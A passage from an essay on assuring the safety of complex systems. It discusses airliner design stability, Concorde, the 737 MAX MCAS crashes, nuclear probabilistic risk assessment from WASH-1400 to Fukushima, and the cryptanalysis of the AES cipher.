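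This works because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so even rare faults eventually appear. Investigators work hard to explain them, sometimes searching the seabed for years, and manufacturers alter the design to prevent a repeat. The lessons are often very specific, such as the shape of a particular window, and would lose their value if the next airliner were completely different. Manufacturers therefore change as little as they can, a habit Downer calls *design stability*.

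Airliner manufacturers have given up a good deal of money by adopting new technology slowly. *Fly-by-wire* controls, which carry the pilot's commands as electrical signals, and composite materials both save weight and therefore fuel, yet manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, and Downer describes them as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

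Regulators can predict how reliable a new airliner will be if earlier airliners have a good record and the new design is close enough to theirs for that record to apply. Making airliners safer also requires learning from what went wrong. Downer concludes that the industry has slowly learned how to build one particular kind of aircraft, and that its success is weak evidence about the reliability of other complex machines, such as nuclear reactors.

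The FAA's guidance supports much of this, and does so more openly than Downer's account of the official position would suggest. It allows manufacturers to cite the service history of similar equipment, which may be enough for simple, conventional systems even where a failure would be catastrophic. It also says that numerical analysis should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

### Concorde's one crash

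Concorde is Downer's example of what happens when manufacturers abandon design stability. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a different wing, special alloys and new landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and between 1976 and 2003 they had one fatal accident, at Paris in July 2000. Downer points out that Concorde made only about 50,000 flights, while the 737 made about 232 million over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

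Both flight counts look wrong. British Airways has reported just under 50,000 flights for its seven Concordes, and Air France operated the other seven, so the true Concorde total was probably closer to 90,000. The 737 figure is too high. Boeing had delivered roughly 500 by the end of 1976 and 4,500 by the end of 2003. Even if none had ever been retired, each would have had to make almost eleven flights a day to reach 232 million, nearly as many as the heavily used Aloha aircraft that lost its roof. The real total was probably about half that, and Downer's number may cover a longer period.

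Concorde flew only about a thousandth as much as the 737, so Downer is right that its record was too short to show that it was safe. The record was also too short to show exactly how dangerous Concorde was. An airliner that averaged one fatal crash per million flights, roughly the normal rate at the time, would have had about a one in twelve chance of at least one fatal crash in 90,000 flights. The day before the Paris accident, Concorde's record would have made it look like one of the safest airliners in the world.

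The cause of the crash supports Downer's argument better than the rate does. One of Concorde's tyres burst on a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft, and a piece of the tyre hit the wing, rupturing a fuel tank. Tyre bursts had punctured Concorde's tanks several times before. Its designers had few hours of service to learn from and did not learn enough from that experience.

### What fleet data can establish

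Downer thinks airliners eventually fly enough hours to confirm even the extreme reliability that manufacturers claim. This is true of all their failures combined, but not of any single failure condition. Bishop estimates that the world's jet airliners fly about 50 million hours a year. At that rate, by the 3/*n* rule, it would take 60 years without a single occurrence to show that one condition arises less than once in a billion hours, and every airliner would need to have the same system. The combined limit is much easier to check. If catastrophic failures of every kind may cause at most one accident in ten million hours, 30 million hours without one are enough to confirm it, and a thousand aircraft fly that many hours in ten years.

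Partial failures also give engineers some check on the assumption that an aircraft's three flight computers fail independently, before all three ever fail together. Across a large fleet, one of the three may fail thousands of times, and the records show how often a second failed with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby give engineers' analysis more credit than Downer does. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of surviving another *n*. But if analysis has already made engineers 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same test justifies confidence in about another 10*n* hours. A new type of airliner might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to cover that year. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second, when more aircraft are flying.

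On this account too, assurance depends on service experience, but the confidence needed for the first year comes from understanding the new aircraft rather than from its resemblance to old ones. Software is a difficult case for Downer's argument, because a new program can contain bugs that no earlier one had. Software also performs far better than tests can show, which suggests that careful development and analysis contribute a good deal. Downer could reply that engineers know what to specify and check only because of past failures. Without the data that Littlewood and Strigini wanted, it is hard to say how much is due to development and analysis and how much to lessons from past failures.

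Bishop tries to calculate how much fixing faults in service improves safety. Suppose a program has one dangerous fault, engineers have a one in ten chance of removing it each time it causes a failure, and one failure in a thousand leads to an accident. Engineers can then expect ten failures before they remove the fault, and therefore 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet, provided that aircraft stay on the ground while they work. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles. The total depends little on how often the fault causes failures, because engineers find a frequent fault sooner. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this argument and that early passengers might face a higher risk than later ones. The argument also assumes that someone survives nearly every failure and can report it.

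### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that first flew fifty years earlier. Its larger engines sat further forward than the old ones, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

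On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots countered it until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

MCAS's reliance on one sensor did not break the rule against single failures, because that rule covers only catastrophic conditions. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. It assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving and stop it within a few seconds, using a procedure they already knew. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again after the pilots corrected it.

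Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause one. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the pilots' instruments show different speeds and altitudes. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

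The main mistake was in the judgement about what pilots would do, not in the arithmetic that followed. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours may be good enough for a major condition. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the single sensor would have been unacceptable whatever its failure rate. The FAA does not think anyone can yet assign useful probabilities to pilots' errors.

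The MAX also shows how design stability can mislead. Airlines wanted pilots to be able to switch from the previous 737 without simulator training, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the two aircraft as nearly the same. But the record of earlier 737s contained no evidence about software that could repeatedly push the nose down against the pilots on the basis of one sensor. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications" but can never define the difference perfectly. Downer attributes the two crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and does not count them among the accidents that good engineers could not have foreseen.

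Weak oversight seems the best explanation of why nobody stopped the design. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, and its staff did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. A Boeing engineer had already asked the right question in 2015, when he or she asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

The industry learned too slowly from the first crash. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Bishop's illustration assumed that one dangerous failure in a thousand would cause an accident, but false sensor readings are known to have triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. On the other flight, the Lion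 Air aircraft's last before its crash, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew.

### Certification since the crashes

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers and required clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond.

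The FAA rewrote section 25.1309 in 2024, moving the ban on catastrophic single failures from the guidance into the rule. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the old rules could allow an undetected fault to leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than a flight, manufacturers must now show that adding further protection is impractical. They must also limit the probability that the hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the second failure may occur no more than about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined probability at one in a billion per hour.

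Under the new guidance, manufacturers should also verify that pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act, and consider what happens if pilots react late or not at all. Checking these assumptions might have exposed Boeing's mistake. The rule on single failures would not have, because it still applies only to conditions the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic.

These changes apply to new applications for certification, so almost every airliner in service in 2026 was approved under earlier rules. Outside supervision remains just as necessary. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA responded by limiting production. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAXs and 787s, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors.

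## Nuclear reactors: calculated risk with little service record

The nuclear industry cannot learn from a long record of accidents, as aircraft manufacturers do. One severe accident can force people from their homes over hundreds of square miles, and the world has only about 440 power reactors, of many different designs. Russell lists nuclear power plants among the products whose makers supply proof in advance. People wanted strong assurance before the first bad accident, and the industry offered them a calculation of the risk.

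A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop this almost at once, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat, at first a few per cent of full output. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel overheats and can eventually melt. Engineers call this *core damage* when it is severe enough that the radioactive material would endanger the public if it escaped. In most designs, a nearly airtight building called the *containment* surrounds the reactor to hold that material in.

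In 1957 a study for Congress estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric reached the same number in 1966. The company assumed that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied those rates to conclude that all three would fail together once in a million years.

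### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a much fuller calculation. It took sixty people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had meanwhile taken over regulation, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. It was the first comprehensive *probabilistic risk assessment* of nuclear plants. Such an assessment covers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

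American reactors of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted its fuel. The team therefore had to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of smaller failures. An *event tree* starts with an initial fault and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and traces the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of rare faults when any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiply them when all of them must happen.

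Take an invented plant that loses power from the grid once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start. A generator won't start if its battery is flat (1 in 200), its fuel valve is closed (1 in 200) or mechanics have taken it apart (1 in 100), so each fails 1 time in 50. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 2,500. The plant also has a cooling pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and 1 time in 20 it stops before power returns. This branch of the event tree then ends in core damage with a yearly probability of

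1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers do the same for thousands of other branches and add up the results to get the *core-damage frequency*. WASH-1400 put the frequency of core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also estimated that a hundred reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill a thousand people.

Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so Rasmussen's team took many from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. The uncertainty in a single rate generally spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000.

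### One shared cause

Now suppose that one generator failure in ten comes from dirty fuel in a tank that both generators share. Both then fail about 1 time in 430 instead of 1 in 2,500, and the branch ends in core damage about once in 170,000 years, nearly six times as often.

A flood could be far worse. If a flood that comes once every 10,000 years cuts the grid connection and disables both generators and the pump, it can lead to core damage without any further failure. That path is a hundred times as likely as the original branch. If the engineers had left it out of their analysis, no amount of generator testing would reveal the omission.

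WASH-1400 accounted for common-cause failures, but only those the team noticed. Where the team saw that one failure would disable several systems, it replaced the product of their failure probabilities with a single probability.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake disconnected Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant from the grid, and a tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Fuel melted in three reactors. Raju calculates that if each generator independently had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. This calculation is an illustration, but Downer notes that the real safety assessments also relied on false assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of the generators.

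### The 1978 review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether WASH-1400's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. The study had too little data and dealt inadequately with common-cause failures. On the other hand, it left out operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

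The reviewers also thought it impossible in principle to list every accident. An event tree covers only the accidents that someone has put in it, whereas a formal guarantee also covers cases nobody has thought of individually. WASH-1400 conceded that there was "no way of proving" it had considered every sequence that mattered. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify much confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

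In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded WASH-1400's overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had worked on WASH-1400, defended the study. It argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error ranges were far too narrow.

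Ten weeks after Hendrie's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error could matter more. Lewis's group had complained only months earlier that the NRC was not acting on this finding. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says the accident rescued WASH-1400 from irrelevance. The accident showed that the study's method could identify the right kind of accident, though one accident could not confirm the total it had calculated.

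### Seven centuries without an accident

Indian guidelines call for new plants to have a calculated core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that figure from experience would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* counts about 440 reactors, which would take about 680 years to accumulate that much experience. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, cites a lower International Atomic Energy Agency count of 415, which would raise the time to about 720 years. The reactors would also all have to be alike and remain unchanged throughout.

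Accidents can cast doubt on a low predicted accident rate much sooner than their absence can confirm it. Raju counts eight accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel in commercial reactors, over 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, the NRC staff's reply to critics after Fukushima, that a broader count including experimental reactors reaches eleven. The table compares Raju's count and the American record with published predictions.

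| Prediction or record | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, for American reactors | 20,000 |
| Recent estimates for 61 American reactors, average | 20,000 |
| Areva, for its EPR | 1.4 million |
| Westinghouse, for its AP1000 | 2 million |
| Indian operator, for its Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam | 10 million |
| World record, eight accidents | 1,900 |
| World record, counting Fukushima as one accident | 2,500 |
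| American record, one accident | 3,800 |

The last three predictions are for newer designs, and none of the eight accidents happened in a reactor of those designs. A record of older reactors can make the predictions hard to believe without showing that they are false. Raju therefore goes too far in concluding that, even if safety has improved exponentially, the record rules them out with near certainty.

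General Electric's 1966 figure of one accident in a million reactor-years is a fairer test, because the company designed the type of reactor that melted at Fukushima. Reactors with similar containments had run for about 1,900 reactor-years by the time of that accident. If the figure had been right, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 1 in 500. WASH-1400 fits the record better. At its rate, American reactors had about a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident in their first 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island does not refute it.

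Siu and colleagues object that all such comparisons treat every plant as identical and unchanging, although designs, sites and operating rules differ and owners have made many improvements. They concede that analysts should re-examine their methods when predictions differ greatly from the record.

### Downer on reactors

That objection also weakens the industry's own case. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how little those designs had in common with other plants. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is poor evidence about another, then decades without an accident at one plant are also poor evidence about another.

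Downer thinks aviation regulators really rely on the service record of similar aircraft, but nuclear regulators have no comparable record. There are few reactors, and they differ in cooling method, generation and adaptations to local earthquakes and floods. Reactor designs are also less stable than aircraft designs, so lessons from one plant transfer less well to the next. Downer concludes that the nuclear industry does depend on tests and multiplication, the idealised process that aviation only professes to use. He expects reactors to be less reliable than their assessments imply.

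This is persuasive about whole reactors, but less so about their parts, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave a record. Siu and colleagues report that failure rates from operating experience broadly match those in the assessments. When NRC researchers made the same comparison for whole safety systems, the figures agreed reasonably well for four of the five types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Nobody can use these comparisons to check the probability of rare combinations of failures, or whether the event trees have left something out.

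### What regulators use the numbers for

Siu and colleagues answer that regulators mainly need to know which weaknesses to fix. In the invented plant, for example, adding a third generator that draws on the shared fuel tank would cut the risk from that branch by only about 14 per cent, while giving the two existing generators separate tanks would cut it by more than 80 per cent. Separate tanks would still be the better choice if the grid failed ten times as often as the engineers assumed. But the ranking depends on which causes are listed. Once the flood is included, neither change helps much compared with moving a generator to higher ground.

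Risk assessments repeatedly found that a complete loss of alternating-current power was among the most dangerous events, so in 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring every American plant to show that it could keep its core cool for a set period without that power.

Another reply is that safety doesn't depend on the total alone. The NRC also requires safety margins, inspections and *defence in depth*, several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. The containment at Three Mile Island held in almost all of the radioactive iodine even though the core had melted. Raju still counts the accident as a large release, but by Siu and colleagues' figures, the iodine that escaped was less than a ten-thousandth of the British threshold for such a release. At Fukushima the layers gave less protection because the loss of power weakened several of them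 together.

Near-misses also supply evidence. If the invented plant lost grid power and one generator failed to start, two more failures would lead to core damage, and the probability of both would be 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC ranks real events by a similar calculation and reports on them to Congress every year. But it calculates the probability of the remaining failures with the same kind of model, so any cause missing from the model is also missing from the near-miss figure.

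Siu and colleagues estimate the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over a decade, and say the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. By contrast, Raju reports that a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident in India at "1-in-infinity".

### After Fukushima

The NRC did not replace its calculations with accident statistics after Fukushima. Siu and colleagues say such statistics played no significant part in its response to the accident. Downer wants governments to assume that they cannot know the probability of a meltdown, and to plan accordingly. They would study the consequences of large accidents, prepare for bigger evacuations and reconsider building several reactors on one site, where trouble at one can spread to the others.

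He blames WASH-1400 for ending official study of what a disaster would do by making disasters look too improbable to consider. That is unfair to the study itself, which calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. Lewis's group credited it with the first systematic estimates of delayed cancers and contaminated land. They complained that the executive summary, the part most politicians read, gave too little idea of how bad an accident could be.

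In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators where they should survive a flood or earthquake. Crews can use this equipment no matter what cut the power, even if the cause was not in any event tree, as long as they can reach the reactor and connect it in time.

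## The AES cipher: a quarter-century of failed attacks

A cipher faces opponents who search for its weakest point, unlike the floods and flat batteries that threaten a reactor. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the American government adopted in 2001, protects web traffic, Wi-Fi, phone networks and bank cards. Its design is public, so anyone may look for a flaw. Nobody has proved that AES is free of flaws. People trust it mainly because skilled attackers have been looking for them since 1998 and have found very little.

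### What it means to break a cipher

AES is a *block cipher*, an algorithm that uses a secret key to turn a block of text into a scrambled block of the same size (Mouha, 2021, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). Anyone with the same key can reverse the process. An AES block is 128 bits long, enough for 16 letters, and the key can have 128, 192 or 256 bits. The version with a 128-bit key is called AES-128.

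An attacker can always try every key. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ of them, and a billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken, at least in theory, if someone has a method of finding the key that takes less work than this. They also have a stricter test, which a cipher passes only if someone without the key can't tell its output from a random shuffle of all possible blocks. When judging an attack, they usually assume that the attacker can choose blocks and see how the cipher encrypts them.

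### The one-time pad

In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that one cipher, the *one-time pad*, can withstand an opponent with unlimited computing power. The sender writes a random string of key bits under the message and compares the two bit by bit, recording 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101.

An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 learns nothing about the message. It could have been 0000 with the key 1101, or 1111 with the key 0010, and each of the other fourteen possible messages also fits exactly one key. Since the keys are equally likely, every message is as probable after the interception as it was before. The same argument gives a formal guarantee for messages of any length against every method of analysis, including those nobody has thought of.

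The drawback is that the key must be as long as everything the sender will encrypt with it. To send a four-gigabyte film, the sender must first deliver a four-gigabyte key in secret. Shannon proved that no cipher with the same guarantee can use a shorter key. Each key decrypts an intercepted text to one message, so if there are fewer keys than possible messages, the eavesdropper can rule some messages out.

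The sender also cannot use a key twice, because comparing the two encrypted messages cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two originals. In the 1940s the makers of Soviet pads issued some pages more than once, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Shannon's theorem did not cover messages encrypted with the reused pages, because it assumes that each key is used only once. The theorem also gives no protection against tampering. A thief who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can change the amount without being able to read it.

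An AES key is only 16 to 32 bytes long, and people use it to encrypt gigabytes. By Shannon's argument, an opponent with unlimited computing power could therefore find it. AES can be secure only against opponents with limited power, and a proof of that security would have to show that no shortcut exists.

### Why a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough

The most famous open question about shortcuts is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. A guessed key is easy to check by encrypting a known block with it and comparing the result with the known ciphertext. So if P equalled NP, every cipher that came in versions with longer and longer keys would have a key-finding method whose running time grew no faster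 than some fixed power of the key length. That power might still be too large for the method to be useful.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but proving it would not show that AES is secure. A proof would mean that some problems in NP have no fast general solution, and finding AES keys might not be one of them. It would also concern the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. Finally, the theory describes how running time grows as problems get larger. AES-128 has one fixed size, so the theory treats the number of steps needed to find its key as a constant, whether that number is 2⁴⁰ or 2¹²⁸.

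Computer scientists still do not know which kinds of cryptography can exist. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) mentions the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world described by Russell Impagliazzo. In Minicrypt, there are secure ciphers of the same kind as AES, but there is no public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

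### DES and the search for a successor

The American government had adopted its previous cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the reasons for some of its features remained secret. Its key had only 56 bits. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that a workshop that year judged 48 bits unacceptable, 56 acceptable and 64 better, and that the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman kept objecting for years. In 1997 thousands of computers working together found a DES key in 96 days by trying one key after another. The following year, a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

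The government had already tried a secret design. In 1993 it announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher for use in a special chip, and a system that let officials with a court order recover the keys. Five invited experts examined SKIPJACK and reported no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it, but they convinced few people. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the key-recovery system. When the NSA finally published SKIPJACK in 1998, academics soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 *rounds*, the repeated scrambling steps that make up a cipher.

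Smid led the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) search for a replacement for DES. NIST held an open competition, asked for complete public designs and invited everyone to attack them. It received 15 valid entries from ten countries, many from people also among the world's best codebreakers. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers discussed possible attacks as soon as the designers had finished presenting. A group that included members of two rival teams worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference.

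By the next conference, seven months later, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 entries. In an informal poll there, 84 people wanted to drop MAGENTA and one wanted to keep it. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had 77 votes in favour and one against.

NIST chose Rijndael in 2000 and published it as AES at the end of 2001. In Smid's account, three of the other four finalists had a "large" security margin and Rijndael only a "good" one, but Rijndael ran fast on everything from smart cards to large computers. The organisers had worried that the NSA might privately report a classified weakness in an entry, which would have forced them to reject it without saying why. They discussed this with the NSA and found no good solution, but the situation never arose.

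### What the designers proved

Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, give a plain account of how AES works. It arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid, combines them with part of the key, and then repeats the same round ten times (12 or 14 times with the longer keys):

1. It replaces each byte with another, using a fixed table called the *S-box*.
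2. It shifts the rows sideways, which moves the four bytes of each column into four different columns.
3. It mixes the four bytes of each column together. (The last round omits this step.)
4. It combines the grid with more key material.

Daemen and Rijmen designed AES to resist *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of blocks that differ in a chosen way and looks for an output difference that turns up too often. The S-box is the step that makes this difficult, since the last three steps either change a difference in a way the attacker can predict or leave it alone. For any given difference between two input bytes, each possible output difference occurs for at most 4 of the 256 byte values, so its probability is at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶.

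An S-box is *active* if the two blocks differ in the byte that enters it. The designers' *wide trail strategy* ensures that many S-boxes are active. If two versions of a column differ, the numbers of differing bytes before and after the mixing step add up to at least five, so a single changed byte becomes four. Any two successive rounds therefore contain at least five active S-boxes. Because the row shift scatters each column, a similar argument applies to groups of S-boxes, so any four successive rounds contain at least five active groups, each with at least five active S-boxes, for a total of at least 25. One pattern that reaches this minimum has 1, 4, 16 and 4 active S-boxes in successive rounds.

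A *trail* specifies the difference at every stage. Over four rounds, the probability that a pair of blocks follows a given trail is at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁷ pairs of blocks with any given starting difference, so even if an attacker encrypted all of them, the expected number that followed the trail would be at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. A similar bound covers *linear cryptanalysis*, which uses equations between input, output and key bits that hold slightly more often than chance.

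The count of 25 is a theorem about the actual AES, but the step from that count to 2⁻¹⁵⁰ assumes that the key material in each round is independent, whereas AES derives all of it from one key. Attackers can also ignore the intermediate stages and look only at the first and last differences, which many trails may connect. In 2007 Liam Keliher and Jiayuan Sui put an upper limit of about 2⁻¹¹³ on the total probability of all such trails. At that limit, about 16,000 of 2¹²⁷ pairs would produce the attacker's chosen difference, so the limit alone does not rule out the attack.

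The bounds also do not cover other kinds of attack. In the *square attack*, which the designers knew about, the attacker encrypts 256 blocks that are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, combining the 256 results bit by bit, as with the one-time pad, always gives zero. This pattern is certain to occur, so limits on the probability of trails do not prevent it. Attackers can extend it to break six rounds, two more than are needed to make any single trail useless.

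Kara writes in *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard* that the consensus on AES rests on decades of attacks on shortened versions rather than on formal proof, and adds a proof against attacks that use differences that can never occur. In 2021 Tianren Liu, Stefano Tessaro and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that AES with enough rounds is almost *pairwise independent*: for any two different blocks, a random key gives a pair of outputs distributed almost exactly like two different blocks drawn at random. This rules out basic differential and linear attacks without counting trails, but their proof needs more than 9,000 rounds. Two years later, with Angelos Pelecanos, they needed 192 rounds for a version of AES with most of the mixing removed, and seven for a version with random secret tables in place of the S-boxes.

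All these results assume independent key material in every round, which cannot be true of AES-128. For any two input blocks, there are about 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs of output blocks, and the cipher's 2¹²⁸ keys can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Shannon's counting argument therefore rules out even pairwise independence for the real cipher. Researchers have extended the idea to *t*-wise independence, which concerns *t* blocks at a time, but a real attacker may see millions of blocks and choose each one after studying the previous one.

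### Seven rounds out of ten

Because the proofs leave so much uncovered, cryptographers measure the strength of AES by how many rounds people have broken. In this table, the complexities of the best attacks on five and six rounds come from *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), and the rest comes from Mouha and from Nasr and Carlini.

| Rounds of AES-128 | Work, in encryptions | Time for a billion computers at a billion encryptions a second |
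|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2¹⁶ | An instant |
| 6 | 2⁴⁰ | An instant |
| 7 (2013 attack) | 2⁹⁹ | 20,000 years |
| 7 (2026 attack) | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ | 24 to 104 years |
| 10 (full cipher) | about 2¹²⁶ | 3 trillion years |

Attacking seven rounds takes far more work than attacking six. A desktop computer could do the work for six in less than an hour. The 2026 attack on seven rounds also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choice under one key. A billion devices, each encrypting ten gigabytes a second, would take about two million years to do that.

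The last row shows that AES is already broken by the strict definition. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, describes a way to find the key of the full AES-128 with a computational complexity of 2¹²⁶·¹, about a quarter of the work of trying every key. The method still goes through all the keys, but shares some of the calculation between them. Mouha considers this a weakness in the cryptographic sense, because such a large saving is not available against every cipher, but it makes no practical difference.

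A more serious weakness appeared in 2009, in the versions with longer keys. In a *related-key attack*, the attacker sees text encrypted under several unknown keys and knows how the keys differ. Such an attack takes about 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps against all 14 rounds of AES-256, instead of 2²⁵⁶. It takes only 2⁴⁵ against ten rounds, whereas the best single-key attack on ten rounds takes 2²⁵³. The wide trail bounds do not apply, because they hold only when both blocks in a pair are encrypted under the same key. Differences between the keys can cancel differences between the blocks and leave far fewer S-boxes active. Users can avoid the problem by generating each key at random, which is good practice anyway.

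Excluding related-key attacks and the biclique attack, Mouha puts the *security margin* of AES, the number of rounds beyond those that anyone can attack, at three or four, depending on the key length. AES-128 has 10 rounds, and the longest version anyone has broken has 7. That ratio of 1.43 is close to the factor of 1.5 for aircraft wings, but engineers can estimate how often gusts will exceed a wing's limit load, while nobody can estimate how often someone will find a better attack on AES. Mouha finds no agreement on how large the margin should be, though he thinks one round would be risky.

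This margin has been stable. When NIST chose Rijndael, attacks reached six or seven of its ten rounds, and 26 years later they still reach seven. Mouha notes that the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson has suggested using fewer rounds. Longer keys also provide a margin against quantum search. A large quantum computer could search 2¹²⁸ keys in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, but would need about 2¹²⁸ steps for AES-256.

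None of this protects a badly written AES program. On many processors, looking up a value in a table takes less time if that value was used recently, and an attacker who measures the delays can find the key within minutes. During the competition, evaluators thought that lookups always took the same time. Intel later added AES instructions to its processors, largely to prevent such attacks.

### How much failed attacks are worth

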